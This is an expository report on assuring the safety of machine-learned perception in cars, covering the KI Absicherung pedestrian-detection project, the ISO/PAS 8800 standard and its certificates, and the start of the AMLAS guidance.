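### From a street junction to a claim that someone can test

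The consortium used emergency braking for pedestrians as its example. The safety engineers started with the ways such a system can cause harm, chiefly by failing to brake when a pedestrian is dangerously close for the car's current speed. From these they derived requirements for the network that detects the pedestrian in the image.

They then had to describe the environment in which the network would operate. Valeo led the writing of an ontology for pedestrians at a junction, a formal vocabulary of what can appear in the street scene and how the parts relate. It covered light sources and sensor effects as well as people, and one worked example dealt with the probability that a pedestrian wears sunglasses. A team can use such a vocabulary to check whether its images cover the operational design domain, for example whether any of them show a pedestrian carrying an umbrella.

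The images came from simulation. The exact position of each pedestrian in a simulated scene is already known, so nobody has to label the images by hand, and a simulation can show a child running into the road without putting a real child in danger. The German Aerospace Center, DLR, worked on such rare and difficult situations. Two companies, BIT Technology Solutions and Mackevision, delivered the images in batches.

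The data caused a lot of trouble. The partners had agreed on a common label format in November 2019, but the two companies had still not fully implemented it by mid-2021. Engineers wrote scripts that downloaded the data together with fixes and "fixes for fixes". In one batch, a faulty camera matrix made it impossible to project the three-dimensional boxes around pedestrians into the images. The partners did not have enough data to train detectors that produce such boxes until the first half of 2021, with a year left in the project. Until then, the developers had relied on public datasets.

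Other partners developed measures to find or reduce the networks' weaknesses. Some measures change the network, some read its internal state, and some only compare its inputs and outputs. Schwalbe (2023) calls the weaknesses "safety concerns" in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a presentation from Continental. They include brittleness (small disturbances change the output), unreliable confidence values, wrong labels and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. A concern becomes dangerous when something triggers it. For example, if snow begins to fall and the network has not learned to cope with it, the network could overlook a pedestrian and the car would not brake.

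A measure is of little use in a safety case unless someone can say which claim it supports and how well. Working this out took the partners most of the project. Safety engineers had written requirements for the network, but some were vague and some overlapped. Valeo proposed splitting them into "atomic aspects", each covering a single safety property as concretely as possible, and then led the discussions that assigned metrics to them. For instance, a claim about pedestrians half hidden behind a parked van needs a metric that accounts for how much of each person is visible, which a detector's average precision does not. The final list was ready in the second half of 2021.

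The partners drew the whole argument in Goal Structuring Notation. To keep it manageable, they grouped parts of it into "safety contracts". Each contract guarantees that a requirement holds, and the argument above it relies on that guarantee without repeating the reasons. A separate team can then work on the contract's contents. At the end of 2020, it was still under discussion what a guarantee could mean for a network that will always make some errors.

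Developers of measures and safety engineers weren't used to working together, so the project paired them. In a series of workshops, each promising measure got a "safety buddy", a safety engineer who asked the developers what the measure could contribute and drew the matching piece of the argument. From 2021 the workshops dealt with one weakness at a time and compared several measures for addressing it. That year the partners also dropped their original plan of three separate lines of argument, because it had proved less promising.

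### One branch: robustness to disturbances

The branch on brittleness, with Valeo as the safety buddy, shows the method in most detail. The branch's claim is that the network still finds pedestrians despite image disturbances such as glare, sensor noise or motion blur.

One half of the argument concerns development. Volkswagen contributed AugMix, a way of training a network on mixtures of altered images, and the research institute FZI contributed adversarial training, which uses images altered specifically to make the network fail. The argument requires showing that each measure makes the network more robust and has negligible side effects, because a network made robust to noise can get worse at ordinary images.

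The other half tests the finished network. Engineers apply a mathematical model of the disturbance to clean images and compare the network's performance on the clean and disturbed versions. This argument looks much the same for any disturbance, so Valeo drew a general pattern with blanks to fill in. The partners filled it in three times, using a tool from Merantix for brightness and sun, one from Opel for random noise, and one from the testing company neurocat for local motion blur. They ran the tests on a basic network and on one trained with AugMix.

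The tests give performance figures for several disturbances, but the safety case requires a verdict on one claim. Valeo tried to derive this verdict from the figures with Dempster-Shafer evidence theory. Each piece of evidence distributes a total weight of 1 over three options: b for "the claim is true", d for "the claim is false" and u for "the evidence leaves it open". The probability of the claim then lies between b and b + u. If a test gives b = 0.7, d = 0.1 and u = 0.2, the probability is between 0.7 and 0.9. A single probability of 0.8 would not show this uncertainty.

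Valeo's procedure has three steps. First, experts judge the lowest-level claims in the argument, and their judgements are converted into weights. Second, a calculation combines these into weights for the top claim. Third, the result is translated back into plain words that state whether to accept or reject the claim, and with how much certainty. Valeo first tried this on a small argument with two kinds of disturbance, each tested on two datasets.

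Invented numbers for an argument of that shape show how such a calculation can go. The usual formula for combining two independent pieces of evidence about the same claim is Dempster's rule:

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K), where K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂.

K is the weight of the combinations in which the two pieces contradict each other. Suppose the first dataset gives the weights above for robustness to noise, and the second gives b = 0.6, d = 0.1 and u = 0.3. Then K is 0.13 and b is 0.75 / 0.87, or about 0.86. The other two weights are about 0.07 each, so the probability that the network copes with noise is between 0.86 and 0.93. Now suppose the blur tests give a wider range, 0.5 to 0.9. If the two properties are independent, the probability that the network copes with both is between 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43 and 0.93 × 0.9 = 0.84. Nobody would accept a safety claim on that basis, but the engineers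 can see from the wide range for blur that it needs more testing.

The formula has weaknesses that matter for a safety case. Two datasets from the same simulator probably have the same gaps, and the formula then gives the second too much weight. The combined result can also hide a contradiction. If one test gives b = 0.9 and u = 0.1 while the other gives d = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the combined range is 0.47 to 0.53. This narrow range suggests that the chance is known to be about even, although the tests contradict each other and at least one must be badly wrong. An engineer would have to check K, which is 0.81 here, to notice. The first step also still relies on expert judgement, so any errors in that judgement carry through to the result.

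In the last months of the project, Valeo applied the procedure to real test results for two networks and two kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Nagel reports that this led to an easily understood assessment, but gives neither the weights nor the verdict. People outside the consortium therefore can't tell whether the network trained with AugMix would have passed, or how much the judgement depended on the experts' first estimates.

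### Evidence that did not hold up

The project's first complete example was a monitor for unfamiliar images, similar to the detector in the background section. Bosch supplied a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The partners hoped it would reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so that a large error would indicate that the car should not rely on the pedestrian detector. They had already drawn the safety argument, with the autoencoder as evidence, before Valeo tested whether the autoencoder worked.

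The project's own images had too little variety in weather and light for such a test, so Valeo used Synthia, a public set of simulated street scenes. Its engineers trained the autoencoder on scenes at dawn and then tested it on rain, autumn and winter nights. In a few randomly chosen examples the reconstruction errors were higher for the unfamiliar scenes, but over the full set of images the errors for familiar and unfamiliar scenes overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Five other measures did no better. The engineers also checked about 50 further images by eye and found no connection between the autoencoder's errors and the mistakes of a second network, which labels every pixel of the scene. Valeo concluded that it could not confirm that the monitor was effective for its intended use.

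One dataset and one short training run aren't enough to refute the whole approach, and Valeo developed its own detector in the same project. But the episode is a good argument for consortia. A supplier tested a competitor's method, with access to the code, before anyone relied on it, and the negative result is in a public report. Bosch alone would have had little reason to publish it. Schwalbe's presentation includes the general lesson that a method that supplies evidence has to be "known to work".

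The partners applied this rule to other pieces of the argument too. They left out a piece Valeo had written for a method of analysing heat maps (pictures of which pixels influenced the network) because no experiment supported it. They also dropped their first worked example because it was too simplified, dealt with a monitor instead of the pedestrian detector, and followed the plan they had since given up.

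After three years and €41 million, the project had still not solved the more basic problem of how to establish efficiently that a safety measure works. The whole argument depends on such evidence. Two networks trained in the same way on the same data differ a little by chance, so an apparent improvement from a safety measure may be due to chance too. Checking this means training many networks, which takes a lot of computation. Valeo tried to produce several variants with less computation by taking a finished network, sharply raising the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights) and letting the network settle again. In the first trials, the variants differed less from each other than separately trained networks do, so a team that relied on them would mistake chance for progress too often. Later settings didn't match the separately trained networks either,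 though Valeo considered five variants per setting probably too few to judge.

### What the partners planned to do with the results

German funding rules oblige each partner to report how it expects to use its results. Valeo named five product lines, all with a planned start "from 2025":

| Valeo product line | What the project was to contribute |
|---|---|
| Park4U, for parking | Automatic tests for new code; three-dimensional pedestrian detection from cameras alone |
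| Cruise4U | Training methods for detecting distant pedestrians; a detector for unfamiliar weather |
| Drive4U | Pedestrian detection that combines cameras and lidar (laser scanners); one network for several perception tasks |
| Scala lidar | Knowledge of how to simulate lidar data |
| Front and surround-view cameras | Experience with networks for several tasks, for use in combining sensors |

For hardware, Valeo's advance development team in Bietigheim-Bissingen was to receive the results starting in 2023 and pass its own results on to the factory in Wemding in 2024. Software was to go to the parent company in France, which would build it into its existing programs and test it in 2024. The market share estimates are in a separate report that is not public.

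Most entries in the table would improve perception, which is what customers pay for. The weather detector is the clearest example of a safety method in the narrower sense, and the automatic tests help a little with safety. The safety case, the metrics and the evidence theory are missing from the table. Nagel lists the work on safety arguments elsewhere, as successfully acquired knowledge. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the economic studies in the previous section, since firms take up what they can sell. The list dates from 2022 and describes "possible" uses, so it doesn't show that any of these results is in a car today.

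The knowledge probably spread further. Valeo organised a workshop on safe AI for automated driving at one of the main computer vision conferences in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and held a fourth in October 2022, after the project had ended. Nagel expected the workshop to keep the former partners in touch. In 2020, employees of Valeo, Bosch and Continental published a paper on how to structure a safety argument for a neural network. One of them, Schwalbe, explained the project's approach to an industry audience in May 2023. Valeo also planned to bring what it had learned into AIthena, an EU-funded project on trustworthy and explainable AI.

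The partners' written reports have spread more slowly. Intel's 50-page report, *Individueller Abschlussbericht der Intel Deutschland GmbH im Verbundprojekt KI Absicherung* (Grau, Günther and Hagn, 2023), is dated January 2023 but entered the current open repository of Germany's national science library in April 2026. The University of Wuppertal's report, *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022), entered it in March 2026. Readers may download either report for their own use but may not pass it on to outsiders. Engineers may have been able to get the reports elsewhere earlier. Still, a supplier that wanted to learn from the project in 2023 would have done better to hire someone who had worked on it.

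### Standards bodies and a second project

The partners intended from the start to influence standards. One work package had to identify the relevant committees and certifiers, act as their first point of contact, and decide which results to release. In June 2022 Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to ASAM and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800. ASAM is an association that publishes common data formats for developing and testing cars, so the project's ontology and label formats would suit it. Valeo used one of ASAM's formats, the road map format OpenDRIVE, to describe the project's street junction.

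ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, was the more important document for the safety argument to reach. Nagel says that Valeo and other partners were taking part in efforts to write it. Their participation is better evidence of a channel than the announcement, because employees on a committee can contribute what they know without a formal handover of results. But such influence is hard to trace. Neither Nagel nor Fraunhofer IAIS names any of the 147 results as one that a committee adopted, and the companies' experts would have had their own opinions even without the project.

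A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, began in March 2025 and runs until February 2028, with 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project builds on the results of KI Absicherung and again uses pedestrian detection as its example, in three use cases of increasing complexity. Bosch, Continental, Valeo, ZF, Opel, Intel and FZI are among the returning partners. Fraunhofer IKS jointly leads the formal part of the safety argument and is working on ways to measure how far a network fulfils its contract and how much confidence the argument deserves. Valeo had tried to answer much the same question with Dempster-Shafer theory.

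The partners now use real as well as simulated data, and they follow the network through its whole life, including monitoring it in use. They also build on ISO/PAS 8800, which did not exist when the first project ended. TÜV AI.Lab, a company from the assessment industry, and the Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute are now partners. KI Absicherung had only talked to certifiers outside the project. If an assessor helps develop an argument, the partners learn early which parts it would reject, but it may then find it harder to judge the result independently.

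Safe AI Engineering is a second project on the same example. Fraunhofer IKS describes its purpose as laying the foundations for "generally accepted and practical safety certification", which means that these foundations were still missing in 2025. After the first project, a carmaker had a worked example of a safety argument, but no template that it could fill in with its own data and take to an authority. The second project isn't necessarily a sign that the first failed, since research projects often lead to others.

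### Simulated single images

The partners in KI Absicherung developed a method for assuring automated driving but tested it on simulated single images, which is the obvious criticism of the project. Schwalbe describes the use case as pedestrian detection in a single frame. Nagel writes that the test results mostly concern detection in the two-dimensional image and that the partners largely ignored the other parts of perception and planning. The partners also did not plan to demonstrate the results in a moving car.

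Whether a car brakes depends on a series of images. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the car will hit the pedestrian if the detector misses them ten times in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen once in ten billion sequences. But if the network misses a person in a dark coat once, it is likely to miss them again a thirtieth of a second later, and in the worst case the risk is close to 10%. The error rate on single images is the same in both cases, so it can't support a claim about collisions by itself. Simulation adds a second problem, because a network can do well on simulated pedestrians and badly on real ones.

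Part of this criticism is unfair. Valeo also used public recordings of real streets for some of its work and developed methods that use the consistency between successive images. The partners had agreed with a sister project, VVM, that it would cover the complete chain from sensing to driving.

The stronger defence is that the partners wanted to agree on a method. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022), published in a magazine for car engineers, gives the aim as an industrial consensus, with pedestrian detection as the example to demonstrate the method. Its four authors came from Bosch, Volkswagen's software company Cariad, Fraunhofer IAIS and BMW. Simulated images are good enough for agreeing on what a safety argument should contain. They may even be better, since no partner has to show its competitors recordings from its own test cars.

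The defence works for the structure of the argument but much less well for the evidence. Competitors can agree that a safety case needs a branch on robustness without knowing whether any test of robustness predicts what happens on the road. When the partners tested their evidence, some of it failed, even in simulation. Their larger goal, according to Nagel, was to make the remaining risk of using such a network easier to determine, and that requires accurate numbers. The claim that the partners reached a consensus comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the project's leaders. It would be better evidence if a carmaker used the shared structure in the safety case for its own product, but carmakers rarely publish their safety cases.

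KI Absicherung therefore only just reached stage 2, a demonstration with industry, because the companies tried the methods mainly on simulated and public data instead of their own products. People from the project went on to stage 3 when they joined the work on ISO/PAS 8800, but no public record shows that they brought any particular method from the project into that work.

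## A standards committee: ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles

Valeo and other partners of KI Absicherung helped write ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It gives guidance on learned components and other AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. The 172-page document costs 227 Swiss francs, the same as ISO 21448.

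### How the working group operates

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and SAC in China. Any member interested in a subject may send representatives to its technical committee. The committee for road vehicles has a subcommittee for electrical and electronic systems, and that subcommittee's working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", wrote ISO/PAS 8800. Industry and university experts from 17 countries took part, according to *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the American testing company UL Solutions.

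Under the ISO/IEC Directives, ISO's rules of procedure, national bodies nominate the experts, but each expert speaks as an individual in the working group. Countries comment and vote on the draft in the subcommittee, after a "mirror committee" in each country has settled the national position. For ISO, consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, so not everyone has to agree. If the experts cannot agree on a number or a method, the easiest solutions are to change a "shall" to a "should", move the passage to an annex, or leave it out. This probably makes the wording of any such document more general.

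ISO does not pay the experts. Their employers cover salaries and travel, often for several years, so the work attracts organisations that expect to gain from it. A carmaker finds out early what its suppliers will have to deliver, and a testing company can sell audits as soon as the document is published. A university department has less to gain, and its researchers join committees mainly because they find the work worthwhile.

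A publicly available specification (PAS) is easier to pass than a full International Standard. It needs a simple majority of the committee members that vote, whereas a full standard needs two thirds of them in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. But a PAS is valid for only three years, and ISO can extend it only once, by another three. ISO must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 can therefore remain a PAS until December 2030 at the latest.

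For their Gothenburg master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 people in or around the car industry about ISO/PAS 8800. One of them, an industry researcher, saw the early publication as an advantage because people outside the group, such as a professor or even a colleague from his own company, can publish papers about mistakes they find. The group can then write a better version. However, a company that reorganises its development around the first version may have to do so again for the second.

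### Five years of work, and a series to follow

DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German record of the ISO project, gives its start date as 10 September 2021. KI Absicherung then had more than nine months left, and ISO published the document 39 months after work started. This timing was unusually good for a publicly funded project, because KI Absicherung's partners could take their final results straight to a draft that was still open.

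Since then, ISO has started work on several additions, including two technical reports that the group began on 2 June 2026. DIN lists them as ISO/AWI TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and ISO/AWI TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (AWI stands for "approved work item"). Technical reports contain information and examples, not requirements, so neither will require anyone to use a particular metric.

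ISO is also preparing a full standard in several parts, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series, and Part 2 will contain general requirements intended to apply to any AI technology and any application. Later parts can then refine these requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. Part 1 was a preliminary item in ISO's programme in March 2026, and ISO registered both parts as regular projects on 7 October 2026. If they take as long as the PAS did, they will appear in January 2030.

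### What a company has to do

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems, and adapts ISO 21448 to AI systems that work as built but aren't good enough. It also covers cases outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. For some simple AI technologies, ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself.

ISO explains in the introduction that it gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has too many applications in cars and the state of the art changes too quickly. Instead, each project has to make its own argument that its AI is safe, and the document gives principles for doing so. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 binding requirements, all in clauses 7 to 15. The table gives invented examples for a camera network that detects pedestrians.

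| Clause | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7. AI safety management | Defines the life cycle and writes a safety plan | Decides who has to approve a retrained network |
| 8. Assurance arguments | Builds the safety argument and evaluates it | Argues that the network is good enough for city streets by day |
| 9. AI safety requirements | Turns safety goals into measurable requirements | Turns "do not hit pedestrians" into a minimum detection distance |
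| 10. Architecture and development measures | Chooses ways of preventing or containing errors | Adds a monitor for unfamiliar images |
| 11. Data | Specifies, collects, checks and maintains datasets | Looks for people in wheelchairs in the training images |
| 12. Verification and validation | Tests the AI system alone and then in the vehicle | Tests on recordings, in simulation and on a track |
| 13. Safety analysis | Traces errors to their causes | Finds that the network misses people in dark coats |
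| 14. Measures during operation | Collects field data and re-evaluates the argument | Retrains the network when a new kind of scooter becomes common |
| 15. Development tools | Checks that the software used for training can be trusted | Confirms that converting the network for the car's chip leaves its outputs unchanged |

The clause on data is the biggest departure from ISO 26262. It takes up 15 pages and requires a safety analysis of the dataset to find out whether gaps or errors in the data could make the network dangerous. Each safety requirement for the network should also be traceable to the requirements for its data. The suppliers interviewed in the background section had trouble with this kind of documentation.

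Clause 14 deals with retraining. A company has to re-approve a modified AI system before putting it back into operation and periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument, even if nobody has changed the system. The document also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as a learned detector for unfamiliar images.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, which teams carry out under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, and it gives no specific guidelines for development tools that themselves use AI. It focuses on machine learning but omits the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. It also sets no general limit on errors such as missed pedestrians per hour. A subsection on metrics and "threshold design" leaves each team to set its own limits.

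Individual techniques from research are most likely to appear in the annexes. Annex G has about 15 pages on architectural and development measures, Annex H describes typical performance metrics, and Annex B gives an example of an assurance argument. ISO labels all of them "informative", meaning a company can conform without following any of them.

### Which research went into it

The clearest link between a paper and ISO/PAS 8800 is Simon Burton, who chairs the working group. In 2017 Burton and two colleagues published a paper on how to argue for the safety of machine learning in highly automated driving. According to Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld's summary, Burton and his colleagues thought that following ISO 26262 was not enough when a system's behaviour depends on learned parameters. They proposed an assurance case that breaks down the goals for the whole system into performance requirements,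 organised around the causes of inadequate performance, such as gaps in the training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 has much the same structure. ISO's introduction describes a causal model of why AI systems perform inadequately. Teams use the model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce the risk, and the assurance argument combines the results. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld write that this line of work informed the document. They aren't committee members, but the chair's position and the similar structure make their claim very plausible. Burton worked for the supplier Bosch when he wrote the paper and later moved to Fraunhofer IKS, so he took the idea with him from a company through an applied institute into a standards committee. The document was published seven years after the paper.

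Other similarities are weaker evidence. Annex C analyses where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki did in 2017, but any competent group would have had to do the same. The assurance argument also resembles the one from KI Absicherung. Some of the same companies worked on both, and both could have drawn on Burton's earlier work.

These ideas concern how to organise evidence. Burton's approach does not specify how much evidence is enough. A 2018 follow-up paper applied the approach to pedestrian detection and noted that the industry had not agreed on this either. The committee published its document six years later without giving a general answer.

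### Two attempts to apply it

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. They first assigned the trained network and the AI system around it to ISO/PAS 8800. They kept the rest of the vehicle function under ISO 26262, along with the parts of the AI system that involve no AI, such as conventional software that prepares the sensor readings. The simple monitor around the network, described in the background section, forms a natural boundary between the two standards.

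Skoglund and colleagues considered underestimating the battery's charge to be the most dangerous error, because the charger may then overcharge the battery. An overcharged battery can release gas into the passenger compartment. They therefore tested how faulty inputs affect the network's estimates. They took a published network that estimates the charge from the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature, and ran it on public data from an LG battery cell. Then they forced a single bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the network's estimates with those from the correct data.

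The effect of such a fault depends on how the computer stores numbers. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as 64 bits, 11 of which encode a power of two. For example, it stores 0.8 as 1.6 × 2⁻¹ and 0.4 as 1.6 × 2⁻². If the second-to-last of these 11 bits is stuck at 1, 0.8 stays the same because that bit is already 1, but 0.4 becomes 1.6, four times the correct value. The scaled voltage drops below 0.5 as the battery empties. The fault was harmless when the battery was fuller, but the network's estimates went badly wrong below about 44% charge.

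The experiment also shows why engineers have to test the network itself. They could not have predicted from the size of the input errors alone which faults would affect its estimates most. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature readings changed more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults had the smallest effect on the network's estimates. Voltage faults had the largest.

The study is less informative about whether ISO/PAS 8800 makes a battery safer. Faulty sensor values are a familiar problem that ISO 26262 already covers, and a simple range check would catch a scaled voltage of 1.6. The test data contained no charging, which is when the most dangerous error would occur. The two error measures ignore direction, so an estimate 20 points too low counts the same as one 20 points too high. Skoglund and colleagues leave testing the monitor to future work, although their safety argument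 depends on it.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and other engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, uses the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, the perception system may wrongly locate it on the motorway and offer the feature. If the driver accepts, the car can then leave its lane and hit something.

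Under ISO 26262, this hazard falls below level A, because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible. The network that recognises the road would then need only ordinary quality management. But under ISO 21448, any hazard that can injure someone and isn't fully controllable requires a closer look at the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk turns out to be too high, which brings in ISO/PAS 8800. They start from a single sentence, that the system shall use diverse sensing to keep the car within its operational design domain, and derive nine requirements from it. These include:

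- The network must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- It must calculate its confidence that the car is on a suitable road at least five times a second. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the system has 100 milliseconds to alert the driver and begin slowing down.
- Its accuracy may differ by no more than two percentage points between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.

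A supplier can build and test to requirements like these, which it can't do with a demand never to miss a pedestrian. But Abbaspour and colleagues chose the numbers as a proof of concept, and the numbers aren't always consistent. At five calculations a second, ten hours of driving produce 180,000 results. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 wrong results, while the other half of the same requirement allows only one. A real team would have to decide whether to count every result or only separate episodes.

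Abbaspour and colleagues also suggest an example target for the whole system of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the system would meet the target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand led to an undesired event. That may be achievable, since most mistakes would not happen beside a motorway with a driver who accepts the offer, but somebody would have to show it. They propose comparing test results with the target and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high. They haven't built or tested the detector, so the study shows that engineers can use the document to derive requirements, but not that those requirements are right.

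### What the certificates cover

ISO does not certify companies. Assessors do, and several have issued certificates for ISO/PAS 8800, mostly to Chinese companies:

- DEKRA, a German assessor, certified the development process of MUNIK, a Shanghai firm that works on automotive safety, in April 2025. A press release in The Bradford Era's *MUNIK Receives DEKRA’s First ISO/PAS 8800 Certificate* (2025) describes this as the first such certificate in the world.
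- SGS-TÜV Saar certified the carmaker Geely in August 2025. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), its auditors found that Geely's newly established safety process met all the requirements.
- UL Solutions certified the carmaker XPeng in May 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *XPeng Earns ISO 8800 Certification* (2026).
- TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate in August 2026, for the management processes of the development centre of Dongfeng, a state-owned carmaker.

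The certificates for MUNIK, Geely and Dongfeng cover processes. Auditors check, for example, whether a company has rules for specifying its datasets and keeping its safety arguments up to date. Such rules should make dangerous gaps less likely, but a company can have all of them and still sell a car that fails to detect people in fog. XPeng's certificate is for "Automotive AI Safety", which could refer to a process or a product.

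The announcements are also advertising, so their claims to be first should be read with some caution. Internet Info Agency calls XPeng the second Chinese company to earn the certification, after the chip company Horizon Robotics, although MUNIK and Geely had theirs about a year earlier. The agency may be counting only certificates from UL Solutions.

Assessors have an interest in the document's success. SGS-TÜV Saar and TÜV Rheinland both advertise that their experts helped to write it, and both now sell audits against it. This is useful because auditors who took part in the discussions know what the wording is supposed to mean. But it also lets an organisation help to write an unclear requirement and then charge for interpreting it. TÜV Rheinland warns customers that "the requirements are not always clearly defined" and offers them training and workshops. It also offers assessments of individual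 products, which would be much better evidence about safety than a process audit.

In the Gothenburg interviews, by contrast, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800 but that their companies did not formally apply it. They asked 12 of their 18 interviewees about its current use, eight of them in Sweden and three in Germany. Only four of these 12 worked in system or functional safety, and many of the interviewees had no practical experience with the document. The sample is too small to rule out formal use in Europe, but the finding fits the lack of European carmakers among the certificate holders above.

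The interviewees had several reasons to wait. No law requires conformity, and the wording will probably change in the next version. They also found safety standards hard to combine with software that changes constantly. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 both follow the step-by-step V model, while the companies work in short cycles. One industry researcher said that it made no sense to compile a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors were usually reasonable about this.

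The same researcher said of the older standard, "everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant", but in his experience nobody fully was. This is one person's opinion, but it is a good reason to treat a company's own claim of conformity as weaker evidence than an outside audit.

### General principles or fixed numbers

People who write and use the document disagree about whether it should be so general. Zafar and colleagues criticized it in 2024 for providing only high-level guidance and lacking specific activities a team could carry out. Without common limits, a carmaker and its supplier have to negotiate their own, and the company with more to lose from a strict limit may also know more about the network.

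Experts from China and the United States are leading a project that is supposed to fill this gap, and experts from Germany, France and Japan are taking part. The state broadcaster China Radio International (2026) reported in September, in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, that the Chinese standards body SAC had approved the project. The broadcaster calls it an international standard but gives no ISO number and mentions only SAC's approval, so it isn't clear how the project relates to the planned ISO 8800 series.

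Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the main aim was to set quantitative indicators for AI safety and measures to control risk at every stage. As an example, he gave a failure rate for automated driving of at most one incident per 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios.

At 100 km/h, one incident in 10,000 hours is one per million kilometres, the same as the example target of Abbaspour and colleagues. At 30 km/h in a city, it is more than three per million kilometres, so the choice of unit affects how strict the limit is. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 hours, a team would need about 30,000 hours of driving without an incident. A hundred test cars could drive 300 hours each, but after the next retraining the team would have to show that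 the earlier hours are still valid evidence.

Dividing the limit among subsystems makes testing harder. If five subsystems share it equally, each may cause one incident in 50,000 hours, and testing each separately would take about 150,000 hours without an incident. Redundancy could help, since a radar may catch what a camera misses, but only if the two rarely fail at the same time. A fixed limit also requires an agreed definition of an incident. One team might count a pedestrian that the network misses in a single image, while another counts only collisions.

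The speed of change is a good argument for general principles. When work on ISO/PAS 8800 began in 2021, a committee might reasonably have set a limit on missed objects for a separate pedestrian detector. Some manufacturers have since moved to end-to-end networks, which may have no separate detector, and the limit would be useless for a network without one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) says that a justification based only on standards is difficult for this technology because validated standards are lacking. The team, which includes an engineer from Wayve, a British company that develops such networks, constructs its own assurance case, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves room for that approach.

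This argument works best against limits for individual components. A limit on incidents for the whole car, like Li's, would apply whether the car had one large network or ten small ones. It would also let an authority compare two manufacturers, which is hard when each company structures its assurance argument in its own way. But it is difficult to prove that a car meets such a limit, and engineers still need something like the tests, data analysis and arguments in ISO/PAS 8800 to do so.

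ISO's plans combine the two approaches to some extent. ISO is starting with definitions and general requirements, has commissioned a report on metrics, and leaves specific methods to later parts of the series. Safety limits, if ISO sets any, will therefore come last, as in Blind and Gauch's model, where they follow terminology and measurement.

ISO/PAS 8800 has brought the assurance argument for learned components to stage 3, written guidance. The measures in its annexes have also reached stage 3, but only as options. TÜV Rheinland says that evidence prepared under the document "may also be relevant for vehicle type approval and product liability", which would give companies a strong reason to use it. Stage 4 would require a customer, assessor or authority to refuse a product without such evidence, and there is no public example of that yet.

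## University guidance and an open demonstrator: AMLAS and SMIRK

A company that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to write its own argument that its AI is safe. The University of York in England published free templates for such an argument almost four years before that specification came out. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the safety case for a learned component while developing it. A Swedish project followed this guidance for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published the code, the data and the complete safety case.

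### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS covers only the learned component. The team must already have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided how much risk is acceptable. The guidance is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them.

| Stage | What the team does | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements fall to the learned component | Safety requirements for the component |
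| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements for the model | Requirements for performance and robustness, and evidence that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements with a justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of the checks |
| 4. Model learning | Trains several models and selects one | The model, a log of the decisions behind it, and internal test results |
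| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its developers, or proves properties of it mathematically | Verification results and a log of the methods |
| 6. Deployment | Builds the model into the system and tests the whole | A log of the errors to expect, and the results of the system tests |

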